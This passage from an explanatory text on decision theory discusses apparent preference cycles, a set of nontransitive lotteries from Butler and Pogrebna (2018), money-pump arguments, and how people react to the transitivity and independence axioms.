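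An apparent cycle may also come from describing the options too coarsely, as with the tourist who enjoyed train travel. Paula may have bought pears in week 1 for a guest who dislikes apples and apples in week 2 for another guest who dislikes pears.

In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) looked for cycles using lotteries inspired by a mathematical paradox, which can be illustrated with three lotteries that each have three equally likely prizes. They don't think random variation in transitive preferences explains the evidence they report.

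| Lottery | Possible prizes | Chance of beating the next lottery |
|---|---|---|
| X | $2, $4, $9 | 5/9, against Y |
| Y | $1, $6, $8 | 5/9, against Z |
| Z | $3, $5, $7 | 5/9, against X |

Someone who is rewarded only for beating a rival who holds the other lottery should choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. She cares about winning, and X gives her a 5/9 chance of winning against Y but only 4/9 against Z, so "X against Y" and "X against Z" are different options. Someone who simply keeps the prize and still makes these choices can't justify them that way, and the money pumps apply to her.

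People's reactions to the axioms are somewhat more relevant than their choices. When Tversky explained transitivity to his participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. They seem to have accepted it as a standard rather than knowingly rejected it, though this doesn't prove that they were right to accept it. Rosa's two choices don't show whether she would change one of them once she understood the independence axiom, so we can't tell from them whether she would accept it as a standard.
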